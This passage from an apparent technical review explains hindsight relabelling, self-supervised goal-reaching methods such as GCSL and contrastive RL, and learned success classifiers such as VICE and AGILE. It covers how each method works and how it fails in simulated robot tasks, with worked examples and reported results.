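They first tested the off-policy version on six simulated tasks with goal states, including moving a four-legged robot to a position and turning a knob with a robotic finger. HIPI learned at least as quickly as relabelling with final states, future states or random goals. When they cut the tolerance around the goal from 0.01 to 0.003 in one task and from 0.1 to 0.01 in another, only HIPI made progress. However, random relabelling did surprisingly well when they tuned the number of training updates per step, and on some tasks it beat relabelling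 with the final state. Part of the benefit of relabelling may therefore come from training more on varied tasks, not from choosing the right task.

They then turned to three families of tasks for which they considered the existing relabelling rules unsuitable:

- reaching one of 32 target positions, identified only by number
- walking with different weights on torso height, speed, foot position and effort
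- reaching a position within a tolerance that is itself part of the task

HIPI learned faster than random relabelling or no relabelling in all three, and ended with clearly higher rewards in two.

The behaviour cloning experiments used 1,000 demonstrations of half-cheetah running at speeds between 0 and 3 metres per second, 1,000 from a four-legged robot, and 900 of a robot performing nine tasks at a desk. HIPI inferred new task labels after the original ones were removed. Cloning with the inferred labels earned much higher rewards than cloning without labels, which did no better than acting randomly.

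### Comparing an episode with earlier episodes

Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, tackled the same problem without computing a partition function. Their main method, approximate inverse reinforcement learning relabelling (AIR), samples K candidate tasks and compares the new trajectory with N earlier ones. For each candidate v, it calculates the share of earlier trajectories that the new one equals or beats:

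P(τ, v) = (1/N) Σ_j 1[ R_v(τ) ≥ R_v(τ_j) ]

The candidate with the highest share becomes the new task. When each of the two robot trajectories in the example is compared with both, standing still scores 100 per cent for "stay upright" and 50 per cent for "run". The running trajectory gets the opposite scores, so AIR chooses the same labels as HIPI. Only the order of the rewards matters, so adding a constant to a task's total rewards or multiplying them by a positive number has no effect.

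AIR has to score all N earlier trajectories on the candidate tasks, which made it much slower than the other methods in the two experiments with N = 500. Li and colleagues' faster alternative, advantage relabelling, picks the task with the largest R_v(τ) − V(s_0, v), where V is the current policy's expected return from the starting state. Eysenbach and colleagues similarly subtract log Z(v), which in a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state equals the best return that any policy, not just the current one, could get, including the bonus for randomness.

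Li and colleagues tested both methods in five simulated environments, with 10 random seeds each. The tasks were following a curved path, moving a point to a goal while avoiding an obstacle and saving energy, doing the same with a Fetch arm, making a half-cheetah run, jump or flip, and making a four-legged robot run in a given direction. In every environment, both methods learned faster and ended up performing better than random relabelling or no relabelling. AIR sometimes needed only 20 per cent as many interactions as the baselines.

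AIR also did better than hindsight experience replay in the two environments with a goal position. When an agent took a curved route, both methods put the new goal near the end of it. AIR also put the imaginary obstacle inside the curve, which made the detour sensible. Hindsight experience replay left the obstacle where it was.

Li and colleagues also tested the labels directly. They ran a fully trained policy on 1,000 random tasks in the environment with the point and the obstacle, then used each method to identify the original task from 100 candidates. AIR's labels were close to the original tasks but noisy. Advantage relabelling was slightly more precise, except when saving energy was very important, probably because its value estimates were too rough. Picking the task with the highest reward did poorly.

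Choosing data carefully can matter even when every reward is correct. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied learning from a fixed dataset, where the policy has to stay close to the data. They started with 5,000 steps of expert jumping by a simulated walker. Adding more than 25 times as much running data, relabelled with the true reward for jumping, cut the average return on jumping from 1,575 to 885. They propose sharing only the steps with high estimated value for the new task.

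### Relabelling as imitation

Zhang and Stadie (2022), in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*, object that a reward of −∞ at the last step does not match how goal-conditioned Q-learning works in practice. They treat each trajectory as an imperfect demonstration of how to reach the states it visited, and relabelling as a way for the agent to imitate itself.

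Zhang and Stadie's framework uses two distributions. The first comes from the data, by picking a state and action and then a goal from the states that followed. The second comes from the policy, by picking a goal and then seeing which states and actions the policy produces. Training reduces the divergence between them. If the learner matches only the actions, the result is behaviour cloning on relabelled goals, which copies detours along with good moves. Zhang and Stadie therefore add a second aim, reaching the goal in as few steps as possible. They show that Q-learning with relabelled goals and rewards of −1 and 0 combines the two aims. It imitates past behaviour and also raises the value of each action for reaching the next state, which the action is known to have reached.

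This helps explain why copying every action can do harm. In a four-room maze, adding behaviour cloning to hindsight experience replay lowered the success rate from 86 to 83 per cent. Copying only actions that appeared to bring the agent closer to the goal raised it to 96 per cent.

The framework also led Zhang and Stadie to compare rewards of −1 and 0 with rewards of 0 and 1. Since the two differ by a constant, the same policy is optimal under both as long as the episode continues after success. But rewards of −1 and 0 were crucial for learning on the Fetch benchmark, and on a task where a simulated hand rotates a block, only the agent with those rewards learned. They attribute this to the size of the Q-values. Adding 1 to every reward raises the final Q-values by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99, and learning diverged with these larger values.

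*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) offers another possible explanation. Raising every reward by a constant is equivalent to starting the value network with lower estimates, which makes untried actions look bad. With rewards of −1 and 0, a network that starts near zero would make untried actions look good, so the agent would explore more.

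The effect depends on the task. Zhang and Stadie also tested five tasks with a limited set of actions, and on four of them the two conventions' success rates were within about 3 percentage points. On the fifth, landing a spacecraft, the success rate was 51 per cent with rewards of −1 and 0 and 39 per cent with rewards of 0 and 1. Still, a constant that makes no difference in theory can determine whether an agent learns. This is a practical concern when a reward model leaves each goal's offset undetermined, as models trained on preferences can.

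### The reward of every task is still an input

Li and colleagues list the reward function among the inputs to their algorithm, and HIPI needs it too. In the half-cheetah experiment, Eysenbach and colleagues discarded the target speeds but kept the formula that scores any trajectory at any speed:

r_ψ(s, a) = −|speed − ψ| − 0.05 ‖a‖²

The robot that put the tape in the bowl had no such formula for instructions other than the commanded one. Inferring the task increases the need for a known reward, because the learner must score each trajectory on many tasks before it can choose one.

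Related methods also assume that the reward for each task is known. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021), in *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, extended relabelling to agents that must discover their task by exploring. They hide the task from the policy, but the training procedure still computes the reward for the task it substitutes. *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) assumes known rewards for all tasks, and suggests learning a reward function from the data in the special cases where rewards are unknown. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption strong.

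### How an error in a learned reward spreads

Suppose a reward model replaces r_ψ, and let e_ψ(τ) be the error in its total score for a trajectory. The error changes R_ψ(τ) directly. It also changes Z(ψ), which depends on the scores of all trajectories. The net change in the exponent of the relabelling formula is

e_ψ(τ) − log E_{τ′ ~ p(τ′ | ψ)} [ exp(e_ψ(τ′)) ]

where the expectation is over trajectories drawn from the ideal distribution for the task. If the model makes the same error on every trajectory, the two terms cancel. If it overrates only some trajectories, they don't.

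A false positive on one trajectory can make another trajectory less likely to get the right label. In the example with the standing and running robot, suppose the reward model gives standing still a score of 6 for the "run" task instead of 1. Then log Z(run) rises from 4.05 to 6.13, and the normalised "run" scores become −0.13 for standing still and −2.13 for running, the same as the scores for staying upright. Each trajectory is now equally likely to get either label. The running trajectory's chance of getting the "run" label has fallen from 89 to 50 per cent, although the model scored that trajectory correctly.

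Underestimating a reward causes a different problem. Suppose the model scores standing still correctly but gives running only 1 for the "run" task instead of 4. Because log Z(run) also falls, the running trajectory still gets the "run" label 81 per cent of the time. But an off-policy algorithm then trains on rewards from the same model, which scores running no higher than standing still. Behaviour cloning avoids this problem because it uses only the label.

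Estimating Z(ψ) from a small batch adds more error. A score that is 5 too high multiplies a step's contribution to the average by e^5, or about 148, so one overrated step can dominate a batch of 32. The labels of the other steps then depend on whether that step is in the batch. Even without this problem, the comparison set is hard to choose. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) identifies finding a representative set of non-optimal trajectories as a key challenge. Soft Q-values also carry errors from later rewards back to earlier steps.

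AIR limits the effect of some of these errors. If the model's estimate for one of the N earlier trajectories is too high, it can lower another trajectory's score by at most 1/N, however large the error. But if the estimate for the new trajectory itself is too high, AIR will still attach the wrong task to it.

Neither HIPI's nor AIR's experiments used a learned reward, so they did not measure these effects. The 2022 paper by Yu and colleagues gives some idea of how much learning the reward might reduce performance, although it shared data between tasks in a different way. On four simulated tasks with doors and drawers, the average success rate with the true rewards was 59 per cent when all the data was shared and 70 per cent when it was shared selectively. Three methods that learned the rewards from limited labelled data reached 41, 22 and 1 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for no sharing.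 The best of the three had a success rate of 99 per cent at closing a door and 0 per cent at opening one.

Giving every shared step a reward of zero did better than all three learned rewards, with an average of 56 per cent, or 71 per cent with selective sharing. Although zero is the wrong reward for any shared step that succeeded at the new task, Yu and colleagues argue that it can be safer than a learned reward because it never overrates a step, whereas training pushes a policy towards the steps that a reward model overrates.

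## Can the learner avoid the problem by treating every reached state as a goal?

A learned reward can do more harm than a constant zero, which is a reason to look for methods that need no reward at all. If every goal is a state, then each state the agent visited is a goal it reached, so its data need no separate labels. The agent can train on its own episodes without a reward function, demonstrations or human judges. Researchers call this self-supervised learning.

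Treating every reached state as a goal works well when the operator wants the agent to reach a particular state. But every such method still has a reward. It contains a rule for what counts as reaching a state and how much speed matters, and the operator may not agree with that rule.

### Copying the actions that led to a later state

The simplest method is goal-conditioned supervised learning (GCSL), which Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*. It applies behaviour cloning to the agent's own relabelled episodes:

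1. Sample a commanded goal and run the current policy for T steps.
2. For each state s_t and each later state s_{t+h} in the episode, store the example (s_t, a_t, s_{t+h}, h). It means that a_t is a good action in s_t when the goal is s_{t+h} and h steps remain.
3. Train the policy to maximise the average of log π(a | s, g, h) over all the stored examples.
4. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

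GCSL gets six examples from the three-bit episode that went from 000 to 001, then to 101 and back to 001. One of them gives flipping bit 3 as the action to take in 000 to reach 101 in two steps, which Q-learning needed two passes through the data to learn. GCSL never labels a step as a failure, so it also avoids the possible false negative in the first row of that table.

Another of the six examples looks like a mistake. It recommends flipping bit 1 at 001 when the goal is 001 and two steps remain. But every action in this task flips a bit, so the agent has to leave 001 and come back if it is to be there at the end. And the end is all that matters to GCSL, whose objective is

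J(π) = E_g [ P(s_T = g) ]

This is the same as giving a reward of 1 if the last state equals the goal and 0 otherwise. Ghosh and colleagues point out that this reward gives the agent no reason to find the shortest path, and that it favours reliable routes over risky shortcuts. The method depends on this reward, because an episode that wanders is still a perfect demonstration of how to end in its final state, even though it is a poor demonstration of how to get there quickly.

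Ghosh and colleagues proved that

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C

where J_GCSL is the imitation objective, C is a constant, and α is the largest difference between the new policy's action probabilities and those of the policy that collected the data. The penalty grows quickly. With 50 steps and an α of only 0.01, it is already 0.98, while J is a probability and cannot exceed 1. A second theorem doesn't require fresh data, but it applies only to deterministic environments. That restriction matters because GCSL shares hindsight relabelling's bias towards lucky actions.

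GCSL also sees far more examples of nearby goals than of distant ones. An episode with 50 actions contains 50 pairs of states one step apart but only one pair 50 steps apart. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning with Sub-Goal Prediction* (2023) found this imbalance in all three of the environments it examined.

### Estimating which states are likely to follow

Copying treats every recorded action as correct. Contrastive reinforcement learning instead compares actions by how likely each one is to lead to the goal. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues developed it in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The central component is a critic f(s, a, g), a network that scores action a in state s for goal g. It turns the state and action into one list of numbers and the goal into another, and the score is their inner product. Training works as follows:

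1. Take a state s and action a from a stored episode.
2. Draw a positive example s⁺ from later in the same episode. The gap is random, and long gaps are less likely.
3. Draw a negative example s⁻ in the same way, but starting from a randomly chosen step in the data.
4. Adjust the critic to increase log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻))), where σ converts a score to a probability between 0 and 1.
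5. Adjust the policy to choose actions with high scores for the goal.

The critic is therefore a classifier that guesses whether a given state really followed s and a. Let p(g | s, a) be the probability of drawing g as a positive example, and p(g) the probability of drawing it as a negative one. The best possible classifier assigns g a probability of p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)] of being positive. Solving for the score gives

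f*(s, a, g) = log [ p(g | s, a) / p(g) ]

Suppose a state makes up 5 per cent of all the future states in the data, but 20 per cent of those that follow one action and 10 per cent of those that follow another. The optimal scores are log 4 ≈ 1.39 and log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the policy prefers the first action. Dividing by p(g) doesn't change this choice because p(g) is the same for both actions. The learner never has to calculate p(g), which acts as a partition function.

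Eysenbach and colleagues also identified the reward that this procedure optimises:

r(s, a, g) = (1 − γ) P(s′ = g | s, a)

The Q-function for this reward is exactly p(g | s, a). The learner estimates that Q-function directly, so it never needs to compute the reward.

The stored episodes were collected under many different commanded goals, so the critic estimates how often g follows an action across all of them. That may be much less often than when the agent is trying to reach g. Eysenbach and colleagues' proof that the policy improves requires discarding episodes whose probability under the commanded goal differs too much from their probability under the goal reached. This filter could make performance worse in practice, so they left it out of their main experiments.

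Those experiments compared contrastive learning with hindsight relabelling, behaviour cloning on relabelled goals, and a model of future states. Only the contrastive method solved the hardest manipulation task, moving an object from one bin to another. When the agents had only camera images, it succeeded less than half the time on this task and on a pushing task, but the other methods made no progress. The model of future states did better at steering a four-legged robot through a maze, where the goal was just a pair of coordinates.

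Eysenbach and colleagues also applied contrastive learning to fixed datasets from six maze tasks, adding a behaviour cloning term to keep the policy close to the data. It had the best score on five. In the two largest mazes it scored 49 and 54 out of 100, compared with 40 and 48 for implicit Q-learning, a more complex method. Implicit Q-learning did not relabel goals, so part of this advantage may come from relabelling. But behaviour cloning with relabelled goals scored only 32 and 37.

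### Much deeper networks

Contrastive learning has since benefited from scale in a way that other goal-conditioned methods have not. Most reinforcement learning uses networks of two to five layers. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers and measured how many of an episode's 1,000 steps they spent near the goal. Going from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied this number by 2 to 5 in manipulation tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 in tasks with a simulated humanoid. These ratios are so large partly because the shallow networks did badly.

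Performance often improved abruptly as the networks got deeper. A humanoid with a 4-layer network fell or threw itself towards the goal, but with 16 layers it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, an agent with a 64-layer network still collapsed, while one with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. The deep contrastive agents beat the other methods on 8 of 10 tasks. Value-based methods with hindsight relabelling gained nothing from using more than 4 layers.

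Network depth did not make up for poor data. Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on the same episodes, which a third network collected. The deep network did much better than the shallow one when the collecting network was also deep, but both did badly when the collecting network was shallow and explored little. Depth also did not clearly help with fixed datasets, where 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate.

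These agents were also given an achieved-goal map that defined which parts of the state counted as the goal, and the evaluation used a hand-set threshold for being near it. The results therefore show what self-supervised learning can achieve once someone has made those choices.

### Learning what counts as close

With camera images, someone would have to make those choices in terms of pixels. Warde-Farley and colleagues, who argued against rewarding visual similarity, built a system called DISCERN that learns its own measure. The agent receives a goal image g from a store of past observations and acts for T steps. A second network then looks at the final image s_T and tries to pick out g from a set that also contains K decoys d_k. It learns an embedding e, which turns each image into a list of numbers of length 1, by maximising

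log [ exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) / ( exp(β e(s_T)·e(g)) + Σ_k exp(β e(s_T)·e(d_k)) ) ]

with β set to K + 1. The agent's reward is e(s_T)·e(g), or 0 if that is negative. DISCERN also relabels some episodes with an observation from near the end, and gives those a reward of 1 without consulting the embedding.

The guessing game trains the embedding to ignore whatever the agent can't influence. In the game Seaquest, the player steers a submarine among fish. The agent's goal can be guessed from the submarine's final position but not from the positions of the fish, so DISCERN learned to match the submarine and ignore the fish. It reached a large share of its goals in Seaquest and in Montezuma's Revenge. Agents rewarded for pixel similarity, or for similarity in an embedding trained to reconstruct images, did not reliably reach goals in either game.

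This reward is weak because it depends on what the agent can already control. When DISCERN had to balance a pole on a cart, it learned to match the cart's position but not the pole's angle. The robot that had to put a green container in a bowl could face the same problem. If it never moves the container early in training, only the arm's pose reveals the commanded goal, and the robot could earn a high reward by copying that pose with the container still on the table.

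Another way to define closeness is by travel time. Venkattaramanujam, Crawford and colleagues (2019), in *Self-supervised Learning of Distance Functions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance between two states as

d(s, g) = ½ m(g | s) + ½ m(s | g)

where m(g | s) is the average number of steps the agent takes to reach g for the first time from s. They train an embedding so that distances between embedded states approximate d. The agent gets a reward of 1, and the episode ends, when the estimated distance to the goal falls below a threshold ε.

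Unlike straight-line distance, travel time depends on walls. In mazes where the goal was a position, agents with the learned distance covered about as many goals as agents with a hand-written one. Progress was slower for a simple moving ball when the goal also included its velocity. For camera images, Venkattaramanujam and colleagues tested only the distance estimates, not an agent trained on them.

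The threshold causes two kinds of false positive. A gripper holding the container just above the bowl may be only a few steps from having it in the bowl, so a loose threshold would accept the near miss. A fixed threshold also accepts more states as the agent improves. If ε is 5 steps, a state from which a clumsy agent needs 20 steps to reach the goal will count as a success once the agent can make the trip in 4, even though the state hasn't changed. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues saw the accepted region grow this way during training. They largely prevented it by estimating distances from a short burst of random actions at the end of each episode, since a random policy doesn't improve.

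### Using the learned similarity to recognise failure

GCSL does not use the information that an episode missed its commanded goal. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* adds this information in a method called GCSL-NF, for negative feedback. A network learns to tell whether two states are close, using pairs at most 5 steps apart in the same episode as positive examples. The negative examples are pairs further apart and pairs from different episodes, which can be mislabeled because two episodes can pass through the same place. The policy network then learns to copy each episode's actions for the goals the episode reached, and to rate the same actions poorly for the commanded goal if the final state was not close to it.

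The table gives the average distance from the target at the end of training in four simulated tasks, so lower numbers are better.

| Task | GCSL | Contrastive | GCSL-NF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 0.187 | 0.065 | 0.085 |
| Central obstacle | 0.341 | 0.213 | 0.152 |
| Four rooms | 0.781 | 0.668 | 0.495 |
| Pushing a puck | 0.306 | 0.465 | 0.078 |

Negative feedback helped most when the direct route was blocked or the agent had to do something else first, such as reaching the puck. It also stopped the agent from reinforcing its existing biases. After a few training steps that favoured moving right, GCSL never recovered, because it kept relabelling rightward episodes as successes. GCSL-NF and contrastive learning both recovered. All of these tasks were small simulations where the agent could observe the goals directly.

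### Goals that a single state does not capture

A goal state specifies everything about the situation, including details that don't matter. Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) encountered this problem in *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*. Their agent ignores the environment's rewards, picks its own goals from the space of possible observations and trains with hindsight relabelling. In a small grid world with a cliff, it reached about 80 per cent of all goals, all that were physically possible. It also found the best route to the environment's own target slightly sooner than an agent trained on the real reward. On a slippery grid, it took two to three times as long as that agent to perform similarly.

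The third task was to drive an underpowered car up a steep hill. The car only had to pass a certain position, at any speed, but an observation consists of a position and a velocity, so the agent's goal was to reach that position with zero velocity. Åström and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out many ways of completing the task. The agent reached the hilltop only intermittently, though the agent given the real reward was not reliable either. They are working on goals that specify a range of values instead of a point.

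The photograph of the green container in the bowl has the same problem, since it also specifies the positions of the arm and the tape. DISCERN's solution works for things the agent can't control, such as the fish, so it doesn't work for the tape, which the robot can move even though its position is irrelevant to the goal.

The opposite error also occurred in two tasks from *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure*, where the agent had to stop at a target. The agent trained with contrastive learning got close to the target but neglected its velocity. In the simpler task, its final velocity error was 0.256, compared with 0.013 for GCSL-NF. The paper attributes this to the negative examples. Position is usually enough to tell whether two states come from the same episode, so the critic learns little about velocity. Episodes provide evidence of what the agent can change and how episodes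 differ, but not of which details the operator cares about.

An instruction that many states satisfy creates a different problem. Suppose the container is in the bowl in three of the possible states, and action A reaches each of these 20 per cent of the time. Action B reaches the first 30 per cent of the time and otherwise fails. Action A succeeds 60 per cent of the time, twice as often as B. But if the operator's photograph shows the first state, a learner that maximises the chance of reaching that state will choose B.

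In principle, the contrastive critic could handle this by adding up the probabilities of all the states in the set G that satisfy the instruction:

p(G | s, a) = Σ_{g ∈ G} p(g) exp( f*(s, a, g) )

However, deciding which states belong in G requires the same check as hindsight relabelling, so it still depends on the unknown reward.

The problem also exists in the other direction, since one state can satisfy several instructions. *Learn Goal-Conditioned Policy with Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains agents on goals given as images or text without comparing states with those goals directly. One policy produces a variety of behaviours, a network learns to recognise which behaviour led to a state, and a second policy earns its reward when that network recognises the same behaviour in what it does. The method must be given a function that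 converts the first policy's states into images or text, and the theoretical analysis assumes that this function is one-to-one. A simulator can draw an image of a state, but ordinary instructions do not match states one-to-one.

Finally, some goals concern how the agent does something or what it avoids. For "Put the container in the bowl without touching the tape", the final state can be the same whether or not the arm touched the tape. Similarly, the humanoid that threw itself at the goal and the one that walked there had the same goal and were scored only on their success at reaching it.

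GCSL-NF learned two rules of this kind: to stay out of a danger zone, and to pass through a particular corner before heading for the goal. It avoided the centre of the zone even after the experimenters stopped enforcing the rule. But during training, a program checked the agent's behaviour against each rule. The agent could not have learned from its own episodes that the zone was dangerous. This is one reason to add human comparisons to self-supervised learning.

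### Which reward has the learner been given?

Each method has a reward, even if nobody wrote it down.

| Method | Implicit reward for goal g | Differences it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| GCSL | 1 if the last state is g, otherwise 0 | how long the agent took |
| Contrastive learning | (1 − γ) times the chance that the next state is g | features that rarely distinguish episodes |
| DISCERN | learned similarity between the last state and g | things the agent cannot control |
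| Learned travel time | 1 on coming within ε steps of g | anything the agent can change in a few steps |

These rewards can rank routes differently even when the goal is a single state. Suppose a safe route always reaches the goal in 10 steps, while a risky one takes 2 steps but fails permanently 20 per cent of the time, and the agent can stay at the goal once it arrives. GCSL's objective gives the safe route a value of 1 and the risky route 0.8. Under the contrastive reward, arriving after k steps and staying has a value of γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, the safe route has a value of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 and the risky one 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the risky route is better. With γ = 0.99, the values are 0.91 and 0.79, and the safe route is better again. An engineer who changes γ to make training more stable may therefore also change how much risk the agent takes.

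## How can the reward be learned from examples of success?

An agent cannot discover from its own episodes alone which details of a goal the operator cares about, but examples of success can help. For "put the green container in the bowl", the operator could take a hundred photographs of the container in the bowl and vary everything else, such as the position of the tape, the pose of the arm, and the lighting. No single photograph shows which details matter, but a learner can look for what the photographs have in common.

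The usual approach is to train a success classifier, whose output D is a number between 0 and 1, and then train the agent on a reward computed from D. The classifier's positive examples are states in which the goal was met, and its negatives are supposed to be states in which it wasn't. Positives are fairly easy to collect, since the operator can put the container in the bowl by hand without knowing how a robot arm should do it. Negatives have to come from another source, and the choice of source explains most of the differences between methods and most of their failures.

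### Why successes alone are not enough

Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, point out that success examples do not determine how likely each state is to count as a success. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | s) = P(s | success) × P(success) / P(s)

The examples provide information only about P(s | success). The missing term, P(s), is how often the person who supplied the examples was in state s, whether or not they succeeded. Suppose 80 of the 100 photographs show the container upright. An upright container may be more likely to be a success, or the photographer may just have tended to put it down that way.

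Every method therefore needs an assumption about P(s), and many earlier ones implicitly assumed that the person visits each state as often as the agent does. This assumption can fail when their bodies differ. If a person tidies objects onto shelves at eye level while a robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor, the robot will infer that high shelves are more satisfactory. Eysenbach and colleagues also derive a worst-case version that makes no such assumption. Their main algorithm replaces the separate reward model with a classifier trained to predict future success directly, but it still contrasts the success examples with ordinary experience.

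An operator can avoid some of this guesswork by recording failures on purpose. In *PAKT* (2026), a person steers the robot through short attempts and holds a button whenever the state counts as a success, which gives about 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The negatives include deliberate near misses, such as a memory module that is only partly inserted. This is practical for one task, but each additional goal takes new work.

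### VICE: reward as the probability of an event

The agent's own experience is a much cheaper source of negatives. Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, built a method around it called VICE. They treat success as an event e_t that either happens or doesn't at step t, and define the reward as the logarithm of its probability:

r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a)

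The agent only needs an estimate of how likely the event is and never has to observe it. This suits a robot that has to judge from camera images whether it has finished.

The operator must also decide when the event should happen. Fu and colleagues distinguish three "queries": ALL asks for the event at every step, AT asks for it at one particular step, and ANY asks for it at least once before the episode ends. ALL suits tasks such as keeping a unicycle balanced, and is mathematically the same as ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. ANY is closer to what people usually mean by reaching a goal, and needs its own update rule:

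Q(s, a) = log ( p + (1 − p) × E[ exp V(s′) ] )

Here p is the probability that the event happens at this step, Q is the log-probability that it happens now or later, and V is the corresponding value of the next state, s′. The event can happen now or, failing that, later. If its probability is 0.1 at this step and 0.5 over the remaining steps, the total is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Under ALL, the two probabilities would be multiplied, so one step far from the goal could give an otherwise successful episode a low probability.

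In one task, a simulated arm throws a block at a target, using hand-written event probabilities. The ANY and ALL queries led to almost the same average distance from the target (0.61 and 0.59), but the block's closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL.

When nobody can write the event probabilities by hand, VICE learns them in a loop:

1. Collect examples of states and actions at which the event happened.
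2. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
3. Train a classifier to tell the examples from the policy's data.
4. Update the policy using the learned event probabilities and the chosen query.
5. Return to step 2.

The classifier has a fixed form,

D(s, a) = p_θ(s, a) / ( p_θ(s, a) + π(a | s) )

where p_θ is the learned event probability, up to a constant. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to log p_θ(s, a) − log π(a | s). The first term is the reward for the event and the second is a bonus for keeping the policy random.

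Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, with states from a random policy as negatives. They also trained an agent on the true reward, which was 1 inside a goal region and 0 outside it. The table gives the final distance from the goal with the ANY query, averaged over five runs.

| Task | Success examples | Fixed classifier | VICE | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
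| Four-legged robot | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The four-legged robot started 3 metres from its goal, so the fixed classifier did more harm than good there. VICE even did better than the true reward on the two harder tasks, although results with the true reward varied widely between runs of the four-legged robot. Fu and colleagues attribute VICE's advantage to shaping, since the learned probability rises gradually as the agent approaches the goal.

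### AGILE: one classifier for every instruction

VICE learns one event at a time. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a single classifier D(s, g) that takes an instruction g as an extra input. Their method, AGILE, has a fixed dataset of instructions paired with states that satisfy them. Its negatives are states that the agent recently visited, each paired with the instruction it was following at the time. The classifier minimises

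L = E_examples [ −log D(s, g) ] + E_agent [ −log(1 − D(s, g)) ]

and the agent's reward is

r(s, g) = 1 if D(s, g) > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The agent acts in a 5 × 5 grid and can pick up and move coloured blocks. The main task has 990 instructions about spatial relations, such as putting a red circle directly north of a blue square. Bahdanau and colleagues chose a task whose true reward they could also program, so that they could check the learned reward against it.

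AGILE's agent succeeded in 99.5 per cent of episodes. An agent trained on the true reward reached 99.9 per cent with an extra training task, but without that task it learned more slowly than AGILE. AGILE needed about 130,000 examples for its best performance, and with 8,000, or about 8 per instruction, it reached 60 per cent.

They then tried instructions for which they had not written a reward function, such as arranging blocks in a circle or a line. About 390 million states satisfied these 36 instructions. After the agent had trained on 100,000 examples, people judged that it built the right shape in 58 per cent of 200 episodes. The agent succeeded 92 per cent of the time with four blocks on the grid but only 24 per cent with eight, because the extra blocks got in its way.

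### Why a successful agent can lose its reward

AGILE labels everything the agent does as a failure. Most of these labels are correct at first, when the agent rarely succeeds, but more of them are wrong as the agent improves.

For a given instruction, let p_data(s) be the frequency of state s among the examples and p_policy(s) its frequency among the agent's states. The part of the loss that depends on D(s) is

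−p_data(s) log D(s) − p_policy(s) log(1 − D(s))

Setting the derivative to zero gives p_data(s) / D(s) = p_policy(s) / (1 − D(s)), so the best possible classifier is

D*(s) = p_data(s) / ( p_data(s) + p_policy(s) )

If the agent visits each state exactly as often as it appears in the examples, D* is 0.5 everywhere. AGILE gives a reward only for values above 0.5, so a perfect agent gets no reward.

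An imperfect agent can lose its reward too. Suppose half the photographs show the green container upright in the bowl and half show it on its side. The agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time, always with the container upright. For the upright state, D* is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.6) ≈ 0.45, which is below the threshold, so the reward disappears while the agent is still failing 40 per cent of the time. The threshold rewards only states that are rarer in the agent's experience than in the examples.

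Removing the threshold would help in theory, because the best possible classifier still scores a success 0.5 and an obvious failure 0. But a real classifier is trained on a limited number of examples and can memorise them. When the agent's successes look just like the examples, the classifier can reduce its loss only by finding irrelevant differences, such as lighting. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) reports this problem with a simulated arm that had to lift an object. The standard classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it was trained on but increasingly rejected other demonstrations of the same task.

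VICE has some protection because its reward is based on p_θ, not on D alone. When D is 0.5, p_θ equals π(a | s), which can be high. Using p_θ corrects for how often the policy chooses an action in a given state, but not for how often it visits that state. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this biases their negative examples.

### Removing the successes from the negatives

Bahdanau and colleagues' remedy is to rank the agent's states by D and discard the highest-ranked ones before training, since those are the most likely to be successes. They call the share they keep the anticipated negative rate, ρ. With ρ = 25 per cent, the classifier trains on only the lowest-ranked quarter of the agent's states. In the example with the upright container, this would remove all the successes, which make up 60 per cent of the states, and the highest-ranked failures, which make up another 15 per cent.

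The 99.5 per cent result used that setting, and performance remained stable throughout training. With larger values of ρ, the agent learned faster at first, but its performance began to decline after 100 to 200 million steps. Too small a value also has a drawback, because the ranking then discards near misses, which are the most informative negatives. Bahdanau and colleagues recommend tuning ρ separately for each task.

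Xu and Denil treat the agent's experience as unlabelled. If a share η of it consists of successes, the average loss on all of it, with everything labelled as a failure, is a weighted average over successes and failures. Rearranging gives

(1 − η) × loss on failures = loss on all agent data − η × loss on success examples

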